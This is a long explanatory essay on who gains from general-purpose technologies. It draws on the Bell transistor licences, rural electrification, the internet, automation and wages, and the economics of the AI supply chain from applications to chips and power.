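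In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) measured the effect of the licences and training. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so the team counted how often other companies cited 72 of Bell's transistor patents. They compared these with other firms' patents from the same year and field with as many citations before 1952. The two groups were cited at similar rates until the course, after which Bell's patents were cited far more often. The extra citations came to about 135% of what the average comparison patent received, and a disproportionate share came from young and small companies.

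The direction of this result is more certain than its size. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers, which defined transistor patents more broadly, estimated the increase at 52%. Nagler and colleagues also concede that it's hard to find a fair comparison for a once-in-a-century invention, and that some of the new inventions might have come later anyway.

Bell had mixed motives for licensing the transistor. Commentators at the time thought it was trying to appease the government, and its managers were reluctant to draw attention to its market power by charging a lot for licences. Bell's engineers also hoped that outsiders would make the transistor better and cheaper, and that Bell would profit from the improvements. Without the lawsuit, Bell might still have licensed the transistor, though probably on less generous terms. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, believed that the suit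 had allowed the independent chip industry "to really get started".

### What the 1956 decree did

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. Bell also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, so the company that had invented the transistor couldn't dominate computers.

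The decree may have done little to spread the transistor. Nagler and colleagues found no further rise in citations when the royalties fell to zero, and they conclude that access mattered more than price. The evidence for this is limited, because the royalty was already down to 2%. Bell never tried charging 20%, so we can't tell from this result whether a high royalty would have slowed the transistor's spread.

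The decree mattered more for Bell's other inventions, which it had licensed less freely. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents of other firms, again matched by year, field and earlier citations. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups about equally. They began citing Bell's patents more often in 1955, when they could already see the settlement coming, and the gap closed around 1960 as the patents expired. Over that period the decree raised citations by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the additional patents at roughly up to $5.8 billion.

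Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, compared with only about 6% for large, older companies. One likely reason is that Bell had preferred to license its patents in exchange for licences to other companies' patents, which favoured large companies that had patents to offer.

The increase came almost entirely from outside telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. The journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also found a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival that used Bell's technology for free to build a better telephone had nobody to sell it to. The government had wanted to break up Bell, but the Defense Department relied on the company's research and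 lobbied to keep it whole. The Bell System remained intact until a second lawsuit broke it up in 1984.

Citations track invention, so neither study measures how much customers saved or workers earned. The link between Bell's licences and cheap radios and computers is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because many of the licensees later competed with one another. Those companies wanted the transistor for its own merits, but Bell's licences let them use it, and the lawsuit was probably a large part of why the licences were so cheap.

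### Electricity

Electricity had a different pattern of ownership. Private companies wired American cities, and each was usually a local monopoly, because it rarely pays to run two sets of wires down one street. Customers couldn't switch to a rival, so in 1907 states began to appoint commissions to regulate prices. Better generators also kept cutting the cost of power. By 1930 about two thirds of American homes had electricity, even though the industry had so little competition.

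Control of the private power industry became much more concentrated. Holding companies, which exist to own shares in other firms, made this possible. Suppose half the shares are enough to control a company, and a power company's shares are worth $16 million. A holding company can control it with $8 million. A second holding company can control the first with $4 million, and a third can control the second with $2 million. An investor who buys half of the third for $1 million controls the whole $16 million company. Real holding companies also borrowed heavily, so their owners needed even less money of their own. By 1932 eight groups controlled nearly three quarters of the industry. They often charged their own power companies inflated fees, which customers ended up paying. State commissions had trouble policing these fees across state borders.

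Samuel Insull's group, one of the largest, collapsed that year and ruined many small investors. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which stripped away the upper layers of these pyramids and generally confined each group to a single connected regional system. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

Breaking up the holding companies didn't bring electricity to the countryside. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. If a mile of line costs $1,000, that is $20 a home on a street with 50 homes and $333 a farm on a road with three, so power companies saw little profit in serving farms. The Rural Electrification Administration, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1935, made cheap loans for rural lines, mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up. By the early 1950s about nine in ten farms had electricity.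 Farm incomes also rose in the 1940s, so private companies might eventually have built some of these lines without the loans, but many farmers would have waited longer.

OpenAI published a manifesto in June 2026 that likened AI to electricity in the 1920s (Amir, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman lays out his company's vision*). The comparison is apt in ways OpenAI may not have intended. Electricity was then getting cheaper and reaching millions of new homes, but most farms went without it and a few financiers were buying up the industry.

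### The internet

The internet was openly shared at first, and its gains became concentrated later. The US government paid for its early development through the Defense Department and then the National Science Foundation. Its engineers published the protocols, the common rules computers use to exchange data, so anyone could build a compatible device or program without asking permission. In 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the World Wide Web, put the web's basic software in the public domain.

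Telephone regulation also helped. In 1968 American regulators ruled that customers could attach other companies' devices to Bell's network, which gave rivals the access to customers that the 1956 decree had not provided. Households later went online through modems plugged into ordinary telephone lines.

Open protocols didn't stop a few companies from dominating the services built on them. People want to be on the social network their friends already use, and sellers go to the marketplace with the most buyers, so a big platform tends to get bigger. Users still gained much consumer surplus because search engines and social networks charge them nothing, but most of the advertising revenue went to a handful of firms.

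Competition law has had mixed success against these firms. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But the Federal Trade Commission's suit against Facebook, which accused it of buying rivals to squash competition, failed in court in November 2025. The internet offers some support to both sides, since its benefits reached billions of people within a few decades and its largest companies made their founders some of the richest people in the world.

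### Choosing a precedent

Choosing a different precedent can lead to a different conclusion. James Watt's steam engine was also a general-purpose technology, and some historians think his broad patent held back better engines for years, though others dispute this. The transistor would be a less reassuring precedent if Bell had used its patents the same way.

The list of general-purpose technologies is also biased toward those that spread, which makes spreading look normal. People use the term only after most of the economy has taken a technology up. If an owner had kept a promising invention so expensive that few could use it, nobody would now mention it alongside electricity and the transistor.

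Altman has not stuck to one precedent either. By October 2026 he was calling for a new Renaissance. In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, Koopman (2026) objected that this could mean a future of elite patronage for AI, and argued that widespread prosperity would require another Industrial Revolution. But the Industrial Revolution also brought exploitation and inequality. The economist Paul Krugman sees a similar problem in productivity forecasts. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), he calls electrification a good example but thinks commentators should give equal weight to two others: the great boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by any radical new technology, and the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early.

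Deciding which features of a precedent matter before looking at how it turned out helps guard against choosing a convenient one. The Bell case suggests two features, whether rivals can get the technology and whether they can then reach customers. In AI, the closest equivalent to Bell's licences is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An AI company that also controlled the phones, search engines or office software through which most people use AI would come closest to Bell's control of the telephone network. Electricity suggests a third feature, whether there are customers no company can profitably serve.

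These histories give some reason to expect that users will eventually receive most of the value AI creates if its makers have to compete or governments regulate them, but no reason to expect that the owners' fortunes will be small. Altman's conclusion therefore depends on competition or law spreading AI's gains as widely as they spread the transistor's, and the transistor's history can't show that this will happen.

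## How ordinary technologies have made some workers poorer

A new technology can help people as customers and hurt the same people as workers. Hand weavers in early nineteenth-century Lancashire could buy cotton cloth more cheaply than their parents had, but the machines that lowered its price also took away most of their income. Even if competition makes AI very cheap, it may still make some of its users poorer.

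### Tasks instead of jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard model of how this happens. It treats production as a list of tasks. Making and selling a shirt, for example, takes spinning, weaving, cutting, sewing and bookkeeping. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation means machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

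Automation displaces the people who did the task, which lowers demand for their work. But it also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things. This raises demand for the tasks that still need people, and economists call it the productivity effect. New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines, which restores some of the lost work.

In the late eighteenth century, machines took over cotton spinning in Britain, which many women had done at home. Yarn became so cheap that the cotton trade boomed, and weavers prospered for a while because nobody had a good machine for weaving. Then their earnings fell by more than half within about two decades, at first mainly because weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. Power looms later destroyed what remained of the hand-weaving trade. Railways and offices eventually created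 many new jobs, but few elderly weavers got them.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model (*Automation and New Tasks*, 2019), automation always lowers labour's share of income but can raise or lower wages, while new tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Over longer periods, new tasks have still been a major source of work. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940.

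### A small economy with clerks and technicians

Imagine an economy with 100 clerks, 50 technicians and ten tasks. Customers spend the same amount on each task. Total income is 1,000, so each task brings in 100. The clerks do five of the tasks and earn 5 each, while the technicians do the other five and earn 10 each.

Machines now take over two of the clerks' tasks. Output rises by 20% to 1,200 at unchanged prices, so each task brings in 120. The technicians' pay rises to 12. The clerks have three tasks left, which bring in 360, so their pay falls to 3.60. The owners of the machines get the other 240. The clerks also benefit from the productivity effect, since each of their remaining tasks brings in more, but they lose two fifths of their tasks. Output would have to rise by 67% for them to break even.

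A new task could restore most of the clerks' income. If the machines' work needs checking, and this replaces one of the two automated tasks, the clerks have four tasks and earn 4.80 each. If no new task appears but 20 clerks retrain as technicians while output stays at 1,200, the 70 technicians earn about 8.60 each, less than technicians earned before the machines arrived. The 80 remaining clerks earn 4.50 each. Retraining helps the clerks but shifts some of the loss to the existing technicians, even though the machines do none of their tasks.

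The clerks fare worst when the machines are only slightly better than they are. If output rises by 2% instead of 20%, their pay falls to 3.06 and the technicians' rises only to 10.20. Acemoglu and Restrepo call inventions like this "so-so" technologies, and self-checkout tills are a common example. This matters for the ordinary-technology view because a technology with modest effects on productivity can still have large effects on wages. In the 2021 version of a later paper on American wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo explain how major changes in wage inequality can accompany small productivity gains.

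The example leaves out many possibilities, such as clerks working fewer hours, leaving the workforce, or winning part of the machine owners' 240 through a union. It also assumes that customers always spend a tenth of their money on each task. If they instead bought far more clerical work when it got cheaper, the clerks would do better.

### Engels' pause

British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning what wages could buy, rose by only 12%, according to figures from the economic historian Robert Allen quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019). Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) named this pattern after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Allen found that the pattern reversed between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

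Allen thinks the new machinery raised the demand for capital, which increased profits at workers' expense. In his account, factory owners saved much of those profits and invested them in more machinery, until there was enough capital to raise wages and the resulting growth ended the inequality. Marx also blamed labour-saving technology. Other explanations don't involve machinery. As Allen recounts, Ricardo and Malthus expected any rise in income to make the population grow until wages fell back to subsistence, and England's population did roughly double in these sixty years. Britain was also at war with France for much of the period, and from 1815 its Corn Laws kept out cheap foreign grain.

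Historians disagree about the wage figures too. Allen relied on Charles Feinstein's index. Gregory Clark built another with different prices and found that real wages grew considerably faster. Allen replied that Clark's price data were at fault. Anyone building such an index has to estimate what ordinary families paid for bread and rent two centuries ago. Historians also know much more about daily wages than about how many days people worked, and more about men's pay than about women's and children's.

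Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' buying power grew more slowly than output but disputes that their share of income fell much. He distinguishes between what a wage buys and what it costs the employer, measured in the goods the worker makes. Suppose output per worker and money wages both rise by 46%, and the price of what workers make stays the same. Employers then pay the same share of their income in wages as before. But if food and rent also rise by 30%, workers' pay buys only 12% more. These made-up numbers match Allen's totals without any shift from wages to profits.

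In the working-paper version, Crafts advises economists to "look elsewhere" for a historical example of labour-saving technology seriously damaging the labour share. He also thinks technological progress was too modest to raise wages or productivity very fast. If he is right, Engels' pause is weak evidence that machines moved income from workers to owners. Even so, the country industrialised for two generations while the average worker gained little and weavers lost a great deal.

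### American wages since 1980

The United States has much better data. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the country. They estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken since 1980, based on how far the labour share had fallen in the industries that employed the group and how much of the group's work in those industries was routine. A man without a college degree on a car assembly line would score high, and a nurse would score low. Groups that had lost more tasks had much slower wage growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure over four decades to this displacement.

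Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation made the real wages of men without a high-school diploma 8.8% lower than they would have been without it. This estimate is less certain than the result about relative wages, because comparing groups shows that assembly workers fell behind nurses, but not whether automation lowered the assembly workers' pay or just raised the nurses'. To tell which happened, they need a model of the whole economy, including how displaced workers compete for other people's tasks.

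Acemoglu and Restrepo also have no direct record of which tasks machines took over. An industry's labour share can fall for other reasons, for example if a few firms gain the power to charge more or if unions weaken. They tested for both and found that neither played a major role in wage inequality, though their measure picks up some offshoring. The 50% to 70% estimate also covers only differences between groups. Two white American-born men of 45 with business degrees belong to the same group even if one runs a bank and the other a shoe shop, so the study explains little about the very top incomes.

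Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to unions, argued in 2021 that policy was the main cause of the growing gap between productivity and the typical worker's pay. They attributed more than half of the gap to high unemployment, weaker unions and globalisation. Their estimate and Acemoglu and Restrepo's can both exceed half because Acemoglu and Restrepo were explaining why some groups' wages grew faster than others', not why typical pay lagged behind productivity. The causes also interact, since a firm can automate more freely when there is no union to object.

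### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Generative AI is much newer, and researchers have so far found the clearest signs of its effects among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. The most exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest.

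They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap arose because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more young people. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew, particularly for older workers, in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

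Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is better at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, than at what people learn through practice. A 23-year-old accountant has mostly codified knowledge, while her 50-year-old manager has plenty of practical experience. In the clerks' economy, everybody kept their job at lower pay. With AI, base pay has hardly changed so far for the people who stayed, but others were never hired. The average wage leaves out people who were never hired, so it can look healthy while this happens.

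Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, instead of AI. But adjusting for interest rates made little difference, and the employment gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. In the main regressions, employment of young workers fell about 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation had been to college halved this to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work left about 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero.

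This result is hard to interpret. Firms may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for college removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours AI as the cause. However, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

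France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 analysis for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts were also ending, and employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and if growing firms are more likely to do so, their growth could hide the jobs it replaced.

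Another French report, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), links a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs to remote work, on the grounds that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. This overlap between remote work and exposure to AI makes it harder to identify the cause. If firms have become less willing to hire beginners they rarely see in person, exposed occupations will lose young workers whether or not AI can do the work. In the American data, adjusting for remote work reduced the 18-point gap only to about 15 points.

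The AI explanation fits Canada less well. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025 in both high-exposure and low-exposure occupations. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported that a second Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak overall. AI may still have hurt workers in particular occupations. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations were increasingly struggling to find work.

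The three countries' results are compatible if AI has reduced hiring for some beginners without yet reducing employment overall. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies can't yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. The evidence doesn't support the claim that AI is already destroying work in general, or the claim that it has nothing to do with young people's troubles.

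Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. For the next three years, these firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right about prices, customers will gain little, and the productivity effect will depend on how owners and the remaining staff spend the extra income.

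### Workers' share of American income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half. One percentage point of American income is roughly $300 billion a year.

Workers' share of income was around 58% in 1970, and most of the decline since then came before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have caused most of it. Older kinds of automation probably contributed, and globalisation, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms may have too. AI might have caused some of the recent drop, either by replacing workers or by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing. The national figure doesn't show which. If the cause is higher profits at those companies, workers' share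 would fall even if no worker lost a task, because profits would grow faster than pay.

The measure is also imperfect because it leaves out the earnings of self-employed people, part of which is pay for their work. It also uses gross income, which includes the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose a country has an annual income of $100 billion, of which workers get $50 billion. If it builds data centres that bring in another $4 billion a year, all of which goes on replacing their chips, the workers' share drops from 50% to about 48%, although nobody else has become richer.

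### Smaller wage gaps, larger fortunes

Earlier automation mostly hurt people with modest wages. Generative AI can do some of the work of lawyers, analysts and programmers, so it might reduce wage inequality. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli, combined household data with a task model and found that AI could narrow wage gaps while widening wealth gaps.

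AI can narrow the gap in wages while widening the gap in wealth. Suppose an analyst earns $150,000 and owns $1 million of shares, while a cleaner earns $30,000 and owns none. AI takes over some of the analyst's tasks and cuts her pay to $135,000, so she earns 4.5 times as much as the cleaner instead of five times. But AI also raises the return on her shares from 4% to 6% a year, which brings her another $20,000 and leaves her $5,000 ahead overall. The cleaner's income stays the same. If the analyst saves her extra money, the gap in their wealth grows every year.

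In the IMF model, firms also choose how much AI to adopt. They save more by automating a highly paid analyst's tasks than a cleaner's, so they adopt more AI where wages are high. This raises the return on capital further and makes the effect on wealth especially strong. But wages may not become more equal, because AI also makes many well-paid people more productive at the tasks they keep. Which effect is larger depends on the model's inputs, so its results are possible outcomes rather than forecasts.

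The analyst comes out ahead because she has had years to buy shares. A 23-year-old who can't get an analyst's job loses the same kind of income and usually has no investments to make up for it. If AI mainly affects beginners, as the payroll data suggest, some of its losers will be young people who were on their way to high pay, and figures on high earners won't include them.

### How long is a slow transition?

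Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, which should make the change easier to bear. Suppose people stay in an occupation for 40 years and there are equal numbers of every age, so about 2.5% of them retire each year. If demand for their work halves over 20 years, retirement alone can shrink the occupation enough that nobody has to lose a job. If demand halves in five years, only an eighth of the workers retire in that time, and another three-eighths have to lose their jobs.

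When change is slow, employers cut jobs by hiring fewer newcomers rather than dismissing existing workers, a pattern also seen in the American payroll data. A 22-year-old can choose another occupation more easily than a 55-year-old, but a bad start can reduce earnings for years. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian men who left college in a recession earned less than other graduates for about ten years. People who trained for an occupation that machines have taken over could lose more, because demand for their work may not recover as it does after a recession.

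Gradual change can also mean that workers wait a long time for the gains. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, identifies two periods in British and American history when output per worker grew but the average real wage stayed flat and wage inequality rose: from 1770 to 1840 and again since about 1970. The finding for the second period depends a good deal on how one adjusts for prices and counts benefits such as health insurance. In the first period, a British worker who started at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by 1840, when wages began to catch up.

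## Who captures the money AI makes

When an accountant pays $100 for an AI bookkeeping tool, several companies share the money. Suppose the tool's maker keeps $30 and pays $70 to the developer of the model the tool runs on. The developer keeps $25 and pays $45 to a cloud provider to rent computers in its data centres. The cloud provider spends $28 on chips and $5 on electricity and land, leaving $12 for buildings, staff and profit. These figures are made up, and the real split varies a great deal.

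A company also gains less than it receives, because it has costs. The tool's maker might spend its whole $30 on programmers and advertising. If the chips cost only $7 to make, the chip designer has $21 left. Some of that pays for research, and some may be economic rent, which is income above what it takes to develop and make a product. The accountant may never have dealt with the company that gains most from her $100.

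### From the application to the power station

AI application companies are easy to start, because a small team can write a program that sends users' requests to someone else's model. The model's developer can also become a rival. For example, Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, that competes with coding tools running on Anthropic's own models. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) lists application firms with thin profits among the parts of the industry that look most like a bubble.

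Established software companies are in a stronger position. *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur, reports that business software has had gross margins of 75% or more for decades. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product. These companies can also add AI to programs that customers already pay for, as Microsoft does with its Copilot assistant. New companies find it hard to compete with something that seems free.

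Model developers need a lot of money, chips and scarce researchers, but at least three of them offer models of about the same quality. Anthropic's accounts give a good idea of what this business earns. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that revenue was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier and that the operating loss was only $693 million. Excluding share-based pay and charitable gifts, Anthropic made a profit of $1.6 billion, or about 10% of revenue. This measure is generous, since paying staff in shares reduces the other owners' stake in the company.

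Anthropic's third-quarter revenue reached $16.8 billion, with an adjusted margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So the company was close to breaking even while growing extremely fast. Its prices could still be well above the cost of answering customers, because it also spends heavily on training its next models.

Much of what Anthropic earns will go to the companies that supply its computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for those commitments.

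Cloud providers have few rivals because data centres are so expensive. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs forecast of about $765 billion in AI-related capital spending in 2026. Customers also find it hard to leave because they have signed long contracts and many would have to pay to move their data out. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37%, though most of that came from ordinary computing. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users.

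Competition is weakest in chips. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that in early 2024 Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the kind that runs most AI. Google and Amazon have since expanded production of their own chips, but Nvidia still took in $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter of 2026, more than four times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. Nvidia's gross margin has been between 70% and 75% in recent years. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and TSMC buys its most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only one that makes them.

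Physical limits often restrict competition in energy and land. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' use of electricity to roughly double between 2025 and 2030, but new power lines and power stations take years to build. Until they are ready, the owners of existing power stations can earn more without producing anything new. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, paid most power stations about $29 per megawatt a day to be available in the year from June 2024, and about $270 in the following year. Expected demand from data centres was one of the main reasons for the increase. Households pay part of it through their electricity bills, whether or not they use AI.

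### High fixed costs and low running costs

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Running it costs a little for each task. Suppose training costs $10 billion and users give the model 100 billion tasks, each of which costs $0.05 to run and is worth $1.00 to the user. The total gain is $85 billion, which is $100 billion of value minus $15 billion of costs. How the developer and users split that gain depends on the price.

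| Price per task | Developer's revenue | Developer's profit | Users keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $5 billion | –$10 billion | $95 billion |
| $0.15 | $15 billion | $0 | $85 billion |
| $0.60 | $60 billion | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| $1.00 | $100 billion | $85 billion | $0 |

The table assumes that people use the model equally often at every price. In reality, a high price would put some people off, and nobody would get the value of the tasks they gave up.

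Competition can push the price below $0.15. Suppose two developers have each spent $10 billion on equally good models. Because that money is already spent, each developer gains by winning a customer at any price above $0.05. They undercut each other until the price is close to $0.05 and neither can recover its training costs. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. Narayanan and Kapur think that selling access to models comes unusually close to its conditions, because the models are similar, the developers' costs are similar and customers can switch easily.

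Developers can't go on like this forever, so some may leave the market. If they shared the market equally and could charge the full $1.00, the $95 billion left after running costs would pay for nine separate training runs. If training cost $30 billion, the same amount would pay for only three. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading AI systems had grown about threefold a year. But the market is growing too, and they thought it unclear whether it would grow faster than that spending.

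Forecasters expect companies to spend $4 trillion to $8 trillion on AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that to earn this back in five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current output. They conclude that model developers will have to find something more profitable to sell.

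### What holds prices down

Early competition among model developers was good for customers. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including what Microsoft earned from them. Korinek and Vipra report that within about a year, 16 developers had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's prices had fallen steeply.

Open-weight models add pressure because any company with enough chips can run them and sell access. They used to be far behind closed models. On a combined set of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

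Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Companies may reach these scores earlier with models they keep to themselves, so the true gap is probably larger.

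A three-month gap can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the task. Suppose a closed model's summary of a contract is worth $1.00 to a lawyer, while an open-weight model's summary is worth $0.90 and costs $0.06. The open-weight model leaves the lawyer $0.84 better off, so the closed model's developer can't charge more than $0.16. But if only the closed model can find a subtle flaw in the contract, its developer can charge almost as much as finding the flaw is worth to the lawyer. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, similarly says that open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A developer can therefore earn high profits on a new ability, but very little once open models have it too.

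Open weights don't automatically mean low prices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot charged half as much for the model as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol. Running an open-weight model also requires chips. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers after three days, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own computers.

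In *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, an economic historian argues that fears of an AI monopoly are overstated. People willing to wait a few months can have excellent models for free, and chips keep getting cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the computing power of a $10,000 chip will cost about $300 in ten years. The argument works well for ordinary uses such as drafting letters, but less well where people compete, because a trader with last season's model may lose to one with the newest. The essay also claims that no monopoly in the last century lasted more than a few years, but Western Electric dominated American telephone equipment for decades.

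### What pushes prices up

Scarcity is the simplest reason for high prices. While AI chips or the high-speed memory they need are scarce, a cheaper rival can't take on many new customers, so nobody has to cut prices much. Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient software to end this scarcity, though some analysts think the scarcity will keep developers' margins high.

Lock-in could last longer. If moving to another AI supplier would cost a company $3 million and the company plans three years at a time, its current supplier can charge almost $1 million a year more than an equally good rival before the company has a reason to leave. A company that only sends requests to a model has almost no switching costs, because software can redirect the requests to another developer's model. Switching costs more once an AI agent has stored two years of the company's documents, procedures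 and past decisions.

Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect developers to move from selling models to selling products and services that are harder to replace. They studied six older industries that had to build expensive infrastructure, including railways, telecoms and airlines, and found that the builders rarely kept much of the value they created. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and share values fell by roughly $2 trillion. The two partial exceptions were cloud computing, which made it hard for customers to leave, and chip manufacturing, where TSMC has little competition.

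They describe several ways AI developers could keep customers. Developers can offer discounts for long commitments or build a marketplace of add-on programs, although these marketplaces have had little success so far. Employees may lose the skill to work without AI, or grow attached to one model's manner. Less obviously, a client who can't tell good strategic advice from bad, even afterwards, has to rely on the supplier's reputation and may not risk switching to a cheaper one. The most ambitious product is a "digital worker", an agent that a whole team uses like a colleague. A company that has handed its working knowledge to such an agent would find it very hard to stop using it.

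Some of these plans may fail. Large customers have experienced buyers who can insist on the right to take their data elsewhere, and established software companies such as Salesforce and SAP already store much of the data and have no reason to hand it over. The historical evidence is also open to dispute. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's, thinks regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telephone companies couldn't keep more of the value they created. If he is right, unregulated AI companies might keep more of the value they create.

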